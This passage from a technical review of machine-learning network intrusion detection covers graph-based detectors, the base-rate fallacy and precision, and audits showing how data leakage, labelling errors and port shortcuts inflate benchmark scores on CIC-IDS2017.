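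The number of links grows quickly, however. A server with 1,000 flows produces 499,500 pairs of flows that share it. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (Friji, Olivereau and Sarkiss, 2023) gives a stricter definition for directed graphs, which links two flows only if one ends where the other begins. This definition links A → B to both flows from B to C, as a detector of lateral movement would need, but leaves the three scan flows unconnected. The paper's own design links flows with the same source or destination and weights each link by how similar the two flows are.

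ST-GAT, a newer detector, doesn't use hosts at all. Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *ST-GAT*, worked with a version of a public dataset that gave no information about which machines were connected. They divide the traffic into windows of 20 consecutive flows and link each flow to the five others in its window with the most similar features. The model then processes each window in three stages:

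- A graph attention layer updates each flow with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. It computes the weights from the features of both flows, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant neighbours.
- A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information along, reads the 20 flows forwards and backwards.
- A second attention step weights the results from different points in the window, and a final layer predicts the class of the last flow.

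This approach can link similar flows from bots that never contact one another. But a busy sensor may record 1,000 flows per second, so a window of 20 consecutive flows would cover only 20 milliseconds, and the flows would probably come from unrelated machines. A slow scan would contribute at most one flow to most windows.

### Learning without labelled attacks

E-GraphSAGE and ST-GAT both need labelled attacks for training. Anomal-E, by Caville and colleagues, avoids this by creating an artificial task from unlabelled traffic. It keeps the graph as it is but shuffles the flow features among its edges, so that a file transfer's features might end up on a connection to a printer. An E-GraphSAGE layer computes vectors for the real and the shuffled flows. A second component compares each vector with a summary of the whole real graph and learns to tell real from shuffled. It can do this only if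 the E-GraphSAGE layer captures how features normally fit the network's structure.

After training, Caville and colleagues discard the artificial task and pass the flow vectors to an ordinary anomaly detector. They tried four, including an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags a record as unusual if it takes only a few splits to isolate.

Anomal-E has only one layer, and the neighbours' vectors it takes as input contain only ones. A flow's vector therefore depends only on the average features of the flows at its two endpoints. Caville and colleagues remove the port numbers before building the graph. If addresses alone define the nodes, all flows from one machine to another get the same vector, so the detector cannot pick out one malicious connection among many harmless ones between them.

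### Predicting which connections should occur

Detectors of lateral movement often use link prediction, which estimates how likely two nodes are to connect. According to *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025), several of the early models came from recommender systems. Those systems are used to find the links most likely to appear, such as a customer's next purchase, whereas security teams look for connections that occurred although they were unlikely.

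Euler, a widely used detector of this kind, looks for lateral movement by searching for anomalous edges in a graph that changes over time (King and Huang, *EULER*, 2022). It divides the logs into fixed-length snapshots, such as one graph per hour. A GNN computes a vector for every host in each snapshot, and a recurrent network combines each host's vectors over successive snapshots. The same connection can therefore be normal for a host during the working day and unlikely at night.

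Earlier designs mixed the GNN with the recurrent network, so they had to process the snapshots one after another. King and Huang separated the two because the GNN does most of the computation. Several machines can then run the GNN on different snapshots at once, and the recurrent network runs afterward.

*Temporal Link Prediction* (2022), a survey, describes how such models raise alerts. The model uses past snapshots to estimate the probability that each pair of hosts will connect in the next one, and it flags an observed connection as anomalous if its probability is below a chosen threshold. In a hypothetical example, a human resources computer has a probability of 0.95 of connecting to the department's file server and 0.001 of connecting to the domain controller as an administrator. With a threshold of 0.01, only the login to the domain controller would cause an alert.

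An unlikely connection can be legitimate, for instance when a technician repairs an unfamiliar server. In an extended version of *Euler*, King and Huang (2023) report that Euler alone had a precision of 0.243 on real network traffic, which means that about three in four alerts were false. Precision rose to 0.986 when they passed Euler's host vectors to a further alerting stage. Euler may therefore be more useful as part of a detector than as a source of alerts.

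### HyperVision and encrypted traffic

Graphs also suit encrypted traffic because they can be built from addresses, packet sizes and timing. Fu and colleagues built HyperVision for such traffic. It analyses a graph of interactions between flows using clustering (grouping similar items) because they considered a GNN too slow to process such large graphs in real time.

The main difficulty is the number of flows. On the internet link that Fu and colleagues studied, long flows made up 2.36% of all flows but carried 93.7% of the packets. HyperVision therefore treats long and short flows differently:

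- If many short flows share a protocol and a source or destination, they become one edge, which stores a single example of their packet sizes and timing. Thousands of password guesses from one attacker can thus become one edge, even if every guess uses a new port.
- Each long flow keeps its own edge, with counts of how many packets fall into each range of sizes and time gaps.

On a sample of real traffic, merging short flows removed about 94% of both nodes and edges. HyperVision then splits the graph into parts that have no connections with one another and discards those with ordinary totals. In what remains, it selects the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge and clusters the edges around each of these nodes. An edge's anomaly score is:

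α*d* − β*t* + γ log₂(*n* + 1)

Here *d* is the distance from the edge's features to the nearest cluster centre, *t* is the time over which similar edges appeared, and *n* is the number of flows involved. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. A sudden burst of unusual flows scores high, and a pattern that has lasted a long time scores lower. The formula assumes that lasting patterns tend to be benign, so malware that has been contacting its controller steadily could also score lower.

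HyperVision is fast. On a server model from 2012, it built the graph at about 28 Gbit/s, and the detection stage took 0.83 seconds on average. It stored the interactions from 2.82 TB of traffic in 1.78 GB of memory.

### Gains over flow-only models

The published comparisons mostly favour graphs. The scores below are F1 for E-GraphSAGE and HyperVision and macro-F1 for Anomal-E and ST-GAT:

| Detector | Dataset and split | Without a graph | With a graph |
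|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | BoT-IoT, 70% training, 30% test | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| E-GraphSAGE | NF-BoT-IoT, same split | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| E-GraphSAGE | ToN-IoT, 10% sample, same split | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| E-GraphSAGE | NF-ToN-IoT, same split | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anomal-E | NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, 10% sample, 70/30 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Anomal-E | NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2, 10% sample, 70/30 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| HyperVision | 80 attack recordings, each attack-free for the first 75% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
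| ST-GAT | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 70% training, 15% validation, 15% test | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The E-GraphSAGE results are weak evidence that graphs improve detection. Lo and colleagues took the competing scores from other papers, so the models may have been trained on different data or with different preparation. The datasets also consist mostly of attacks. In NF-BoT-IoT, 97.7% of flows are malicious, so a program that labelled every flow an attack would have an F1 of 0.99, higher than E-GraphSAGE's 0.97. E-GraphSAGE did separate the classes, wrongly flagging only 0.38% of benign flows, but F1 is a poor measure of its advantage over other models. It was also poor at identifying the type of attack, and on NF-ToN-IoT it classified none of the denial-of-service flows correctly.

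Anomal-E offers a fairer comparison, because Caville and colleagues tested the same four anomaly detectors on both the original flow features and the graph-based vectors. The table shows the best result for each input when the training data contained no attacks. The gains from the graph-based vectors may still partly reflect the test networks. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 50 dedicated machines launched the attacks, so averaging a machine's flows makes an attacker stand out. An infected office computer also produces legitimate traffic, which would bring its average closer to normal. Caville and colleagues also searched for the best detector settings without describing a separate validation set, and an operator with no labelled attacks could not repeat that search.

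HyperVision has the largest advantage. The 0.45 figure is for FlowLens, which applies a random forest to the distribution of packet sizes and times in each flow. In 44 of the 80 recordings, none of the five competing detectors reached an F1 of 0.80. Fu and colleagues mixed their attacks into real traffic from a Tokyo internet link, which is a more demanding background than a small test network. But each recording lasted only 45 seconds, so these tests show little about attacks that unfold over hours. Some competitors were also unsuited to these conditions. Kitsune, for example, could not keep up with the traffic. HyperVision needs no labels for training, but Fu and colleagues used some of the attack recordings to choose its settings.

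Parkar and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown of where a gain comes from. ST-GAT beat a random forest that classified single flows by 14.3 percentage points. They also tested simple models that received the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the same 20 flows:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network, single flows | 81.7% |
| Random forest, single flows | 82.3% |
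| Random forest, 20-flow summary | 93.9% |
| Simple neural network, 20-flow summary | 95.5% |
| ST-GAT without the graph layer | 95.0% |
| ST-GAT | 96.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from using neighbouring flows in some form. ST-GAT beat the simple neural network with the same context by 1.1 points, and its own score had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points over three training runs. Macro-F1 weights every class equally, but the test set had only three windows for one attack class and nine for another.

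Context from neighbouring flows may be unusually informative in this dataset because the experimenters ran attacks in scheduled blocks. Parkar and colleagues call their evaluation leakage-free because no flow appears in two windows, but they split the windows into training and test sets without keeping those from the same period together. Neighbouring windows from one attack could therefore end up in both sets. They leave a test on separate blocks of time to future work.

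### Time windows, memory and changing addresses

Any detector that uses graphs needs a rule for how much traffic to put in each one. If each graph covers a short time window, the steps of a slow attack can end up in different graphs, while a long window uses more memory and can delay the alert. These graphs, called snapshots, also hide the order of events within the window. If A connects to B and B connects to C, an intruder may have moved from A to C, but only if the connection from A to B came first. Continuous-time graphs keep the exact time of every connection, although Larroche notes that this detail can increase both computation and false positives.

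Window length can also change the data a detector is tested on. Euler merges repeated connections between two hosts in a snapshot into one edge. If an intruder connects to the same server once every ten minutes for an hour, an hourly snapshot contains one malicious edge, while ten-minute snapshots contain six in total. Benign connections merge at different rates, so the share of malicious edges changes too. Larroche therefore warns against comparing scores from different window lengths. When he retested three well-known lateral movement detectors under the same rules, the results differed significantly from the published ones.

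The memory a model needs depends on how much of each neighbourhood it uses. Lo and colleagues used every flow of every host in their tests. E-GraphSAGE can instead take a fixed-size random sample, which limits the memory required but may leave out the few flows that reveal an attack.

Models that learn a separate vector for each address have no vector for a host that was absent from training. E-GraphSAGE applies the same learned weights to every host, so it can compute a vector for a new one as soon as it has some traffic. That vector does not show what is normal for the new host, however, and a link predictor may assign low probabilities to most connections from a new employee's laptop until the laptop has built up a history.

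Addresses also do not identify machines reliably. In OpTC, a public dataset used to test lateral movement detectors, each internal host has several addresses. Of three detectors that Larroche compared, only Euler appears to combine them into one node per host. Without that step, one machine's activity is split across several nodes. Attackers can cause the same split by changing their address, for instance through a virtual private network. The flow-based graph built by Friji and colleagues uses addresses to decide which flows have the same source, although they describe it as immune to false addresses. If an attacker changes address, only the links through a shared destination remain. ST-GAT avoids this problem by ignoring addresses, but it then cannot detect that one machine has contacted hundreds of others. An intruder who controls a machine can also change the graph without changing address,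 by opening harmless connections that alter the machine's neighbourhood.

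## Theoretical arguments about rare attacks and varied traffic

Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so a detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alerts. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how low the false-positive rate would have to be to avoid this. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued more broadly that machine learning is poorly suited to finding new attacks unless the task is narrow.

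### Precision at a low base rate

Suppose a sensor records *N* flows in a day. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The *bN* malicious flows produce *rbN* correct alerts, and the (1 − *b*)*N* benign flows produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

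On a network with one million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 99 correct alerts and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones a day. Its precision would be 99 / 10,098, or about 1%.

Half the alerts are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires *f* = *rb* / (1 − *b*). Here that is 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.01%. The false-positive rate therefore has to fall by a factor of 100, to roughly the base rate itself. Recall matters much less:

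| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision at 99% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 83% |

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson introduced it with a medical example that has the same numbers. A test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

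Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%, and with 70% recall it is 58%. He took that false-positive rate as the target. He also counted every ten records as one event, so 100 false alarms a day would correspond to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of about 2%. In the published tests he compared, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times the target, while the best signature-based detector came close to it. He left open whether detectors could meet the target, and thought that proving it impossible would take as much work as showing it was possible.

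The recall a detector loses when its operator raises the threshold cannot be calculated from the formula, but in one recent test the loss was tiny. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) built a detector of traffic floods for industrial networks that judges windows of 16 flow records. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, they calculated about 7,400 false alerts an hour at 340 decisions per second, and a precision of 14% if one window in 1,000 was malicious. A limit of 0.1% reduced the false alerts to 313 an hour and raised precision to 79%, while the share of missed attack windows rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. However, floods are unusually easy to separate from normal traffic, so raising the threshold may reduce recall more for subtler attacks.

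### Grouped, dependent and ranked alerts

The calculation works for packets, flows, hosts or whole incidents if all three inputs refer to the same unit, but the choice of unit can greatly change the result. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied it to packets. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them and an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This assumes that analysts review every flagged packet separately, which no team would do when thousands of them belong to the same download.

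Grouping alerts by host reduces the workload, but its effect on precision depends on how the false alerts are distributed. Suppose the million flows come from 1,000 hosts with 1,000 flows each, and the 100 malicious flows come from two infected hosts. If the 9,999 false alerts are spread randomly across hosts, each host gets about ten. All 1,000 hosts then become cases, but only two are infected, so precision drops from 1% to 0.2%. However, the infected hosts have about 60 alerts each, so a rule that ignores hosts with fewer than 30 alerts would flag both and almost no others.

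In practice, false alerts tend to cluster. If 50 hosts with the same backup program cause all 9,999 false alerts, grouping alerts by host leaves 52 cases and raises precision to about 4%. The rule based on counts then fails, because the backup hosts have about 200 alerts each and look more suspicious than the infected ones. The rule also can't help with an attack that consists of a single connection.

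Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) counts the base rate per user and proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. A second check on each alert can also raise precision. If it kept 99% of the correct alerts in the example and rejected 99% of the false ones, about 98 correct and 100 false alerts would remain, a precision of nearly 50%. King and Huang's extra alerting stage for Euler improved precision in a similar way. The second check needs different evidence from the first, though, because a second model adds little if it also mistakes the backup program for an attack.

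Dependence between flows does not change the expected number of false alerts, but it makes the false-positive rate harder to measure. Alemayehu and colleagues tested their detector on 469,029 overlapping windows from CICIoT23, a public dataset of attacks on smart devices, and estimated that these held as much information as about 25,000 independent windows. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate ran from 0.42% to 1.74%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would therefore be between about 5% and 19%. Only 12,019 of the windows were benign. Even if these had been independent and the detector had flagged none of them, the test could not have ruled out a false-positive rate of 0.02%, twice the rate the example requires.

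If a detector only ranks cases for review, the team decides how many to examine, so the workload no longer depends on the false-positive rate. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes how to derive the threshold from the number of alerts that operators can handle, such as one a minute. Most of those alerts may still be false. One alert a minute is 1,440 a day, so with 100 malicious flows a day, precision could not exceed 7%.

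Little can also be learned about the top of the ranking from recall and the false-positive rate at one threshold. In the example, the 99 malicious flows could have the highest scores, and an analyst who checked the top 50 would see only attacks. If the malicious flows were spread evenly among the 10,098 flagged flows, the analyst would find one in the top 50 every two days on average.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

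By 2010, researchers had tried dozens of learning methods on network traffic, but Sommer and Paxson found hardly any in operational use. They attributed this mainly to the task rather than the choice of algorithm. Machine learning already worked well for reading printed characters, translating text, recommending products and filtering spam. In these applications, a model finds more examples of what it saw in training. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious, which Sommer and Paxson called a closed-world assumption. They accepted that this can work if the model of normal traffic is very precise or mistakes do little harm.

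Neither condition usually holds on a network. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Traffic is also hard to model precisely because sessions vary widely in size, duration and content. Sommer and Paxson pointed to measurements of a local network in 1989, in which traffic was about equally bursty whether researchers counted packets per hundredth of a second or per 100 seconds. If packets arrived independently, longer intervals would smooth out the bursts. Averaging over a somewhat longer period therefore may not produce a steady baseline, and a threshold loose enough to tolerate the bursts may also let attacks through.

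Training data is scarce because recordings of real traffic contain private information and probably some attacks. When a detector reports an anomaly, the operator still has to work out whether an intruder, a fault or a new program caused it. Evaluation is also difficult because simulated traffic lacks the variety of a real network, real traffic rarely has reliable labels, and attackers can adapt to a detector in ways that no recording contains.

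Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, had already questioned the premise that anomalies are attacks. They traced it to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning about misuse of a single computer, and argued that researchers had applied it to networks without checking it. They cited a study of one department's network in which the anomalies came from a broadcast storm (a runaway flood of messages to every machine), a faulty device, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. Sites also differ in what they consider malicious. File sharing between users' computers, for example, may be against the rules at a military base but routine at a university.

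The argument about unfamiliar attacks applies mainly to anomaly detectors. Supervised classifiers train on labelled attacks, but Zaro's results show that they can still miss many unfamiliar ones. The other difficulties affect both kinds of detector.

### Narrow tasks and later replies

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on machine learning. They advised developers to choose a narrow task, state which attacks they want to detect and in what environment, and explain why their features should separate those attacks from normal activity. They said developers should then examine individual results, including the correct ones, until they understand why the detector works. Gates and Taylor had similarly recommended starting from a specific malicious activity and asking which of its characteristics would be unusual.

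Paxson later helped build a detector of this kind, *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), which looks only for lateral movement and uses login records instead of network traffic. It reconstructs the path of logins that a user takes between machines and reports the most suspicious paths. On 780 million logins from one company over 15 months, Hopper detected 94.5% of more than 300 attack scenarios and raised about nine alerts a day, or one for every 190,000 logins. Earlier systems would have produced nearly eight times as many false positives to detect as many attacks. If real intrusions were rare at the company, most of Hopper's alerts were false, but a security team can check nine a day.

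Axelsson might not have been satisfied with that, because he expected staff to start ignoring alerts if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate. His argument and the case for narrow detectors probably differ mainly on whether a small number of mostly false alerts is acceptable.

Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, reviewed these premises about a decade after Sommer and Paxson. They agreed that no model can cover all benign behaviour, and considered an anomaly most likely to be a false alert. They observed a trend towards detectors for particular threats, such as botnets or data theft. Such detectors probably will not generalise to other attacks, but Rimmer and colleagues suggested that they may not need to. They listed five research directions for lowering the false-positive rate, including combining anomaly detectors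 with signature rules and using knowledge of the network to filter alerts. They called one of the five, realistic evaluation, fundamental and considered it still largely an open question.

Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on a review of ten years of security papers, lists neglect of the base rate among the persistent mistakes in the field. He adds that representative data goes out of date quickly because both systems and attackers change. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), most research on coping with false alerts tries to make them easier to manage after they arrive instead of changing the rules that cause them.

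*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites both arguments as reasons to move to detectors based on language models, which can reason and look up relevant information. A language model may be able to explain alerts better, which would address one of Sommer and Paxson's concerns, but the base-rate calculation still applies. A language model with a 1% false-positive rate would raise the same 9,999 false alerts as in the example.

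### Premises that need measurement

The formula is certain, but it relies on uncertain numbers. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. More than twenty years later, Rimmer and colleagues noted that there were still no historical statistics on how often attacks occur in real networks, and that researchers did not think they could yet measure this reliably.

The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Gates and Taylor cite a day on which 138 outside machines scanned the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. If every scan attempt counts as an attack, most incoming connections that day were malicious, and the detector in the example would have a precision above 99%. But nearly all its alerts would be for scans that few analysts would investigate.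 A useful base rate therefore counts only the attacks that a particular team wants to know about.

False-positive rates need to be measured on the network where the detector will run, in units that match the team's work. It is often unclear what published rates measure. Gates and Taylor found one detector with "false alarm" rates of 4% and 14% in different tests, and could not tell whether these referred to packets or sessions. Erbacher found papers that use the same term for the share of alerts that are false, or even for the share of attacks that a detector misses.

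Whether attacks look unusual also has to be tested empirically, and the result depends on the features. Rimmer and colleagues describe a study by Iglesias and colleagues in which attacks were, on average, further from the bulk of the traffic than benign flows, but the two distributions overlapped strongly.

The least certain premise is about how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. Defenders of noisy detectors reply that analysts can dismiss most false alerts at a glance, but Erbacher points out that nobody had validated this either.

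## Benchmark experiments and audits of their near-perfect scores

Researchers usually measure recall and false-positive rates on public datasets, where many models score above 99%. Several teams have examined how those scores arise by repairing the data, changing how they split it, trying much simpler models and looking at what trained detectors rely on. Most of this work concerns one dataset, CIC-IDS2017.

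### The making of CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017 on a test network. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (Holland, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset as more than 40 GB of traffic from five days, with benign flows and 14 types of attack. The benign traffic simulates 25 users and a few protocols, according to *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023). The institute released the packets and flow features computed with CICFlowMeter, and many researchers use only the features.

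The classes differ widely in size. About 2.27 million of the 2.8 million flows are benign. Hulk, a program that floods web servers with requests, accounts for 231,073 flows. Infiltration accounts for 36, and Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory, accounts for 11.

Creators of such datasets commonly label flows by schedule, so all traffic between the attacker and the victim during an attack counts as malicious. Catillo and colleagues warn that this can mislabel ordinary background traffic. They also cite research in which the dataset's denial-of-service attacks had little effect on properly configured web servers. A detector can therefore score highly by finding attacks that would have done little harm.

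### Random splits and data leakage

Researchers usually shuffle all the flows, train a model on 70% or 80% of them and test it on the rest. Elmrabit and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.997 for a random forest that separated attacks from benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017. Campos repeated the experiment with a 70/30 split and default settings and also got 0.997. A single decision tree did equally well, so more elaborate models can hardly score higher.

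Shuffling flows before splitting them is a problem because one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. CIC-IDS2017 contains 5,879 flows from password guessing over SSH, a protocol for remote login. A random 70/30 split puts about 4,100 of them in the training set and 1,800 in the test set, so the model can classify the test flows by their similarity to training flows. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. On a working network, the next attack has no such near copies in the training data.

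The published scores are also hard to compare. Holland, Mittal and colleagues examined five studies that used CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two had the same class sizes and none matched the original dataset. One study had 66,914 infiltration flows and another had six. Some merged several attacks into one class or left classes out. A difference of half a percentage point between two papers may therefore come from the choice of flows rather than the model.

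### Errors in the flow records and labels

Researchers used CIC-IDS2017 for about five years before several studies reported major bugs in CICFlowMeter. Catillo and colleagues explain that these bugs produced incorrect flow records in both that dataset and its 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. CICFlowMeter also exists in many versions, and users often do not document settings such as the timeout after which it splits a long connection into separate flows.

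Such cuts matter because every fragment becomes a training example. If the program splits a password-guessing connection just before it closes, the first record describes the login attempt, and the second contains only a few closing packets. Those packets look like the end of any other connection, but the record is still labelled "attack". A model can learn to recognise these fragments, which are an artifact of the software, or it can confuse them with benign traffic.

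Engelen and colleagues published a repaired version of the dataset in 2021. Liu and colleagues followed in 2022 with new versions of both the 2017 and 2018 datasets. They went back to the raw packets, improved the way the software divides them into flows and corrected the labels. The 2017 data changed considerably, as the class sizes in Campos show:

| Class | Original: flows (campaigns) | Corrected: flows (campaigns) |
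|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,320 | 1,594,540 |
| Denial of service | 251,723 (5) | 171,645 (5) |
| Port scans and infiltration | 158,840 (2) | 230,869 (3) |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 128,025 (1) | 95,144 (1) |
| Password guessing | 13,832 (2) | 6,933 (2) |
| Botnet | 1,956 (1) | 736 (1) |
| Web attacks | 2,180 (3) | 104 (3) |

Part of the difference comes from Campos's decision to keep only successful attacks in the corrected data. The number of web attack flows falls the most, by about 95%, so a model trained on the original 2,180 learned about web attacks mostly from failed attempts or faulty records.

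Several fixed versions of both the dataset and CICFlowMeter are now in circulation, so if a paper names only "CIC-IDS2017", readers can no longer tell exactly which data it used.

### Holding out whole attack campaigns

To remove the leakage, Campos trained a model on all attack campaigns but one, tested it on the remaining campaign, and repeated this for each campaign. He used random forests and XGBoost with trees of four different depths. He removed some benign flows from the training data to balance the classes, but left the test data unchanged.

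The table gives the best F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic. The false-positive rates are calculated from the class sizes and the published precision and recall.

| Data and split | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017, random 70/30 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.1% | 0.997 |
| Original 2017, held-out campaigns | 0.801 | 0.474 | 3% | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017, held-out campaigns | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.3% | 0.949 |
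| Original 2018, held-out campaigns | 0.870 | 0.686 | 14% | 0.767 |

On the original 2017 data, the model missed more than half of the attack flows when it was not trained on other flows from the same campaign. It did even worse at classifying attacks by type. The best F1 was 0.506, and the model recognised only 0.5% of password-guessing flows.

Campos concludes that many near-perfect results are largely artefacts of flawed evaluation, especially leakage. The corrected data support a weaker conclusion for the simpler task of separating attacks from benign traffic. Campos did not test a random split on these data, but it could raise the best model's F1 by at most 0.051, from 0.949 to the maximum of 1. Leakage may matter more for other models. The random forest's corrected F1 fell from 0.905 with trees three levels deep to 0.797 with trees ten levels deep, which suggests that the deeper trees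 were learning details of particular campaigns.

The large drop on the original data probably has several causes, including faulty records and the fact that the model was often tested on attacks unlike those in its training data. CIC-IDS2017 has only one or two campaigns for most types of attack, so Campos merged similar types. He combined port scans with infiltration, although infiltration contributed only a few dozen flows. When he held out the port scans, the model had almost no examples of that class to learn from, and it identified none of the class's 158,840 flows.

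There was only one DDoS campaign. Campos's precision, recall and balanced accuracy are consistent with one another only if the two-class test included it, so the model was tested on it without having been trained on another DDoS attack. DDoS and port scans together make up about half of all attack flows. The corrected data include a third campaign in the merged scan and infiltration class, so a model may have learned from one scan how to detect another. Some of the improvement from 0.596 to 0.949 could therefore come from more campaigns rather than from cleaner records.

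Campos acknowledges that the public datasets do not identify campaigns, so he had to approximate some of them by day. He also merged attacks by different programs into one class, and calls the result a conservative test of whether a model can generalise within a category. The best scores come from comparing several tree depths on the test results, whereas an operator would have to choose the depth beforehand. On the corrected data, XGBoost's F1 ranged from 0.863 to 0.949 depending on the depth.

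On a network with a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, even the best corrected result would mean about 3,000 false alerts daily and about 3% precision.

### From the 2017 network to the 2018 network

Campos also trained models on one year's dataset and tested them on the other's. The two datasets have the same features and largely the same attack programs, but the institute recorded the second on a different network, with machines in Amazon's cloud.

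| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |

The random forest's F1 of 0.776 is only slightly higher than the roughly 0.73 that a program would get by flagging every flow. That baseline is high because Campos had reduced the benign flows in the 2018 data from about 13.5 million to 2 million, so about 58% of the remaining flows were attacks. The forest wrongly flagged 11% of benign flows. XGBoost wrongly flagged only about 0.1%, but it missed three quarters of the attack flows. The two models may differ mainly in how readily they raise an alert. Comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate would show whether they do.

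These tests used the original datasets, including their faulty records, so they cannot separate the effect of the new network from that of the errors. Campos left out Liu and colleagues' corrected 2018 data because its 63 million flows needed too much computing power and storage.

On the 2018 data, Campos got better recall by training a separate model for each type of attack. Recall rose from 0.2% to 68.4% for DDoS, although only half of the DDoS model's alerts were correct, and from 18.1% to 58.7% for infiltration. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to build detectors for particular attacks, but an operator would have to run several models at once, and Campos did not test how many false alerts they would produce together.

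### One port number or one threshold

Holding out campaigns removes near copies from the training data, but not a cue that all the campaigns share. Such a cue is a shortcut if it separates the classes in one dataset but has no lasting link to the attack. Campos suspected a shortcut in the 2018 data, where models were surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting. In this attack, the attacker plants malicious code in a web page. The evidence is in the payload, which flow records do not contain.

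The destination port is a shortcut in many datasets. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained a small random forest on only the port number or the equivalent service name. They used equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy from the destination port alone |
|---|---|
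| CIDDS-002 (port scans only) | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| CTU-13 (botnets) | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

The simulated users contact only a few services, whereas a port scan tries many ports, so an unusual port nearly always indicates an attack. On a real network, legitimate programs use many more ports. Scores were lower where attacks and simulated users used the same ports. In CIC-DoS2017, for example, both mostly used port 80, the standard port for web traffic, and accuracy was 71.6%.

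These models would be poor detectors even on their own test networks. In CIC-IDS2017, the port model caught 99.1% of attack flows but misclassified about 15% of the remaining benign flows. However, a larger model that combines the port with other features can get a misleadingly high score. D'hooge and colleagues list many published detectors that used the port or service, including some with more than 100 citations.

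Some researchers keep the port because many attacks target a particular service, and hand-written rules use ports for the same reason. D'hooge and colleagues accept that this argument has some merit, but they object that the datasets do not have realistic proportions of attack and benign traffic on each port. If a dataset's creators balanced those proportions, a model could not use the port alone to identify attacks, so D'hooge and colleagues recommend leaving it out. The same applies to addresses and timestamps. Models given only the time of each flow usually reached at least 85% accuracy, because they learned when the experimenters had run their attacks.

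Removing these features does not make the data hard to classify. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested what they call the simplest possible model, a rule that makes one comparison on one feature, such as whether the average packet from the server exceeds a certain size. They also averaged the outputs of all such rules that had any predictive value.

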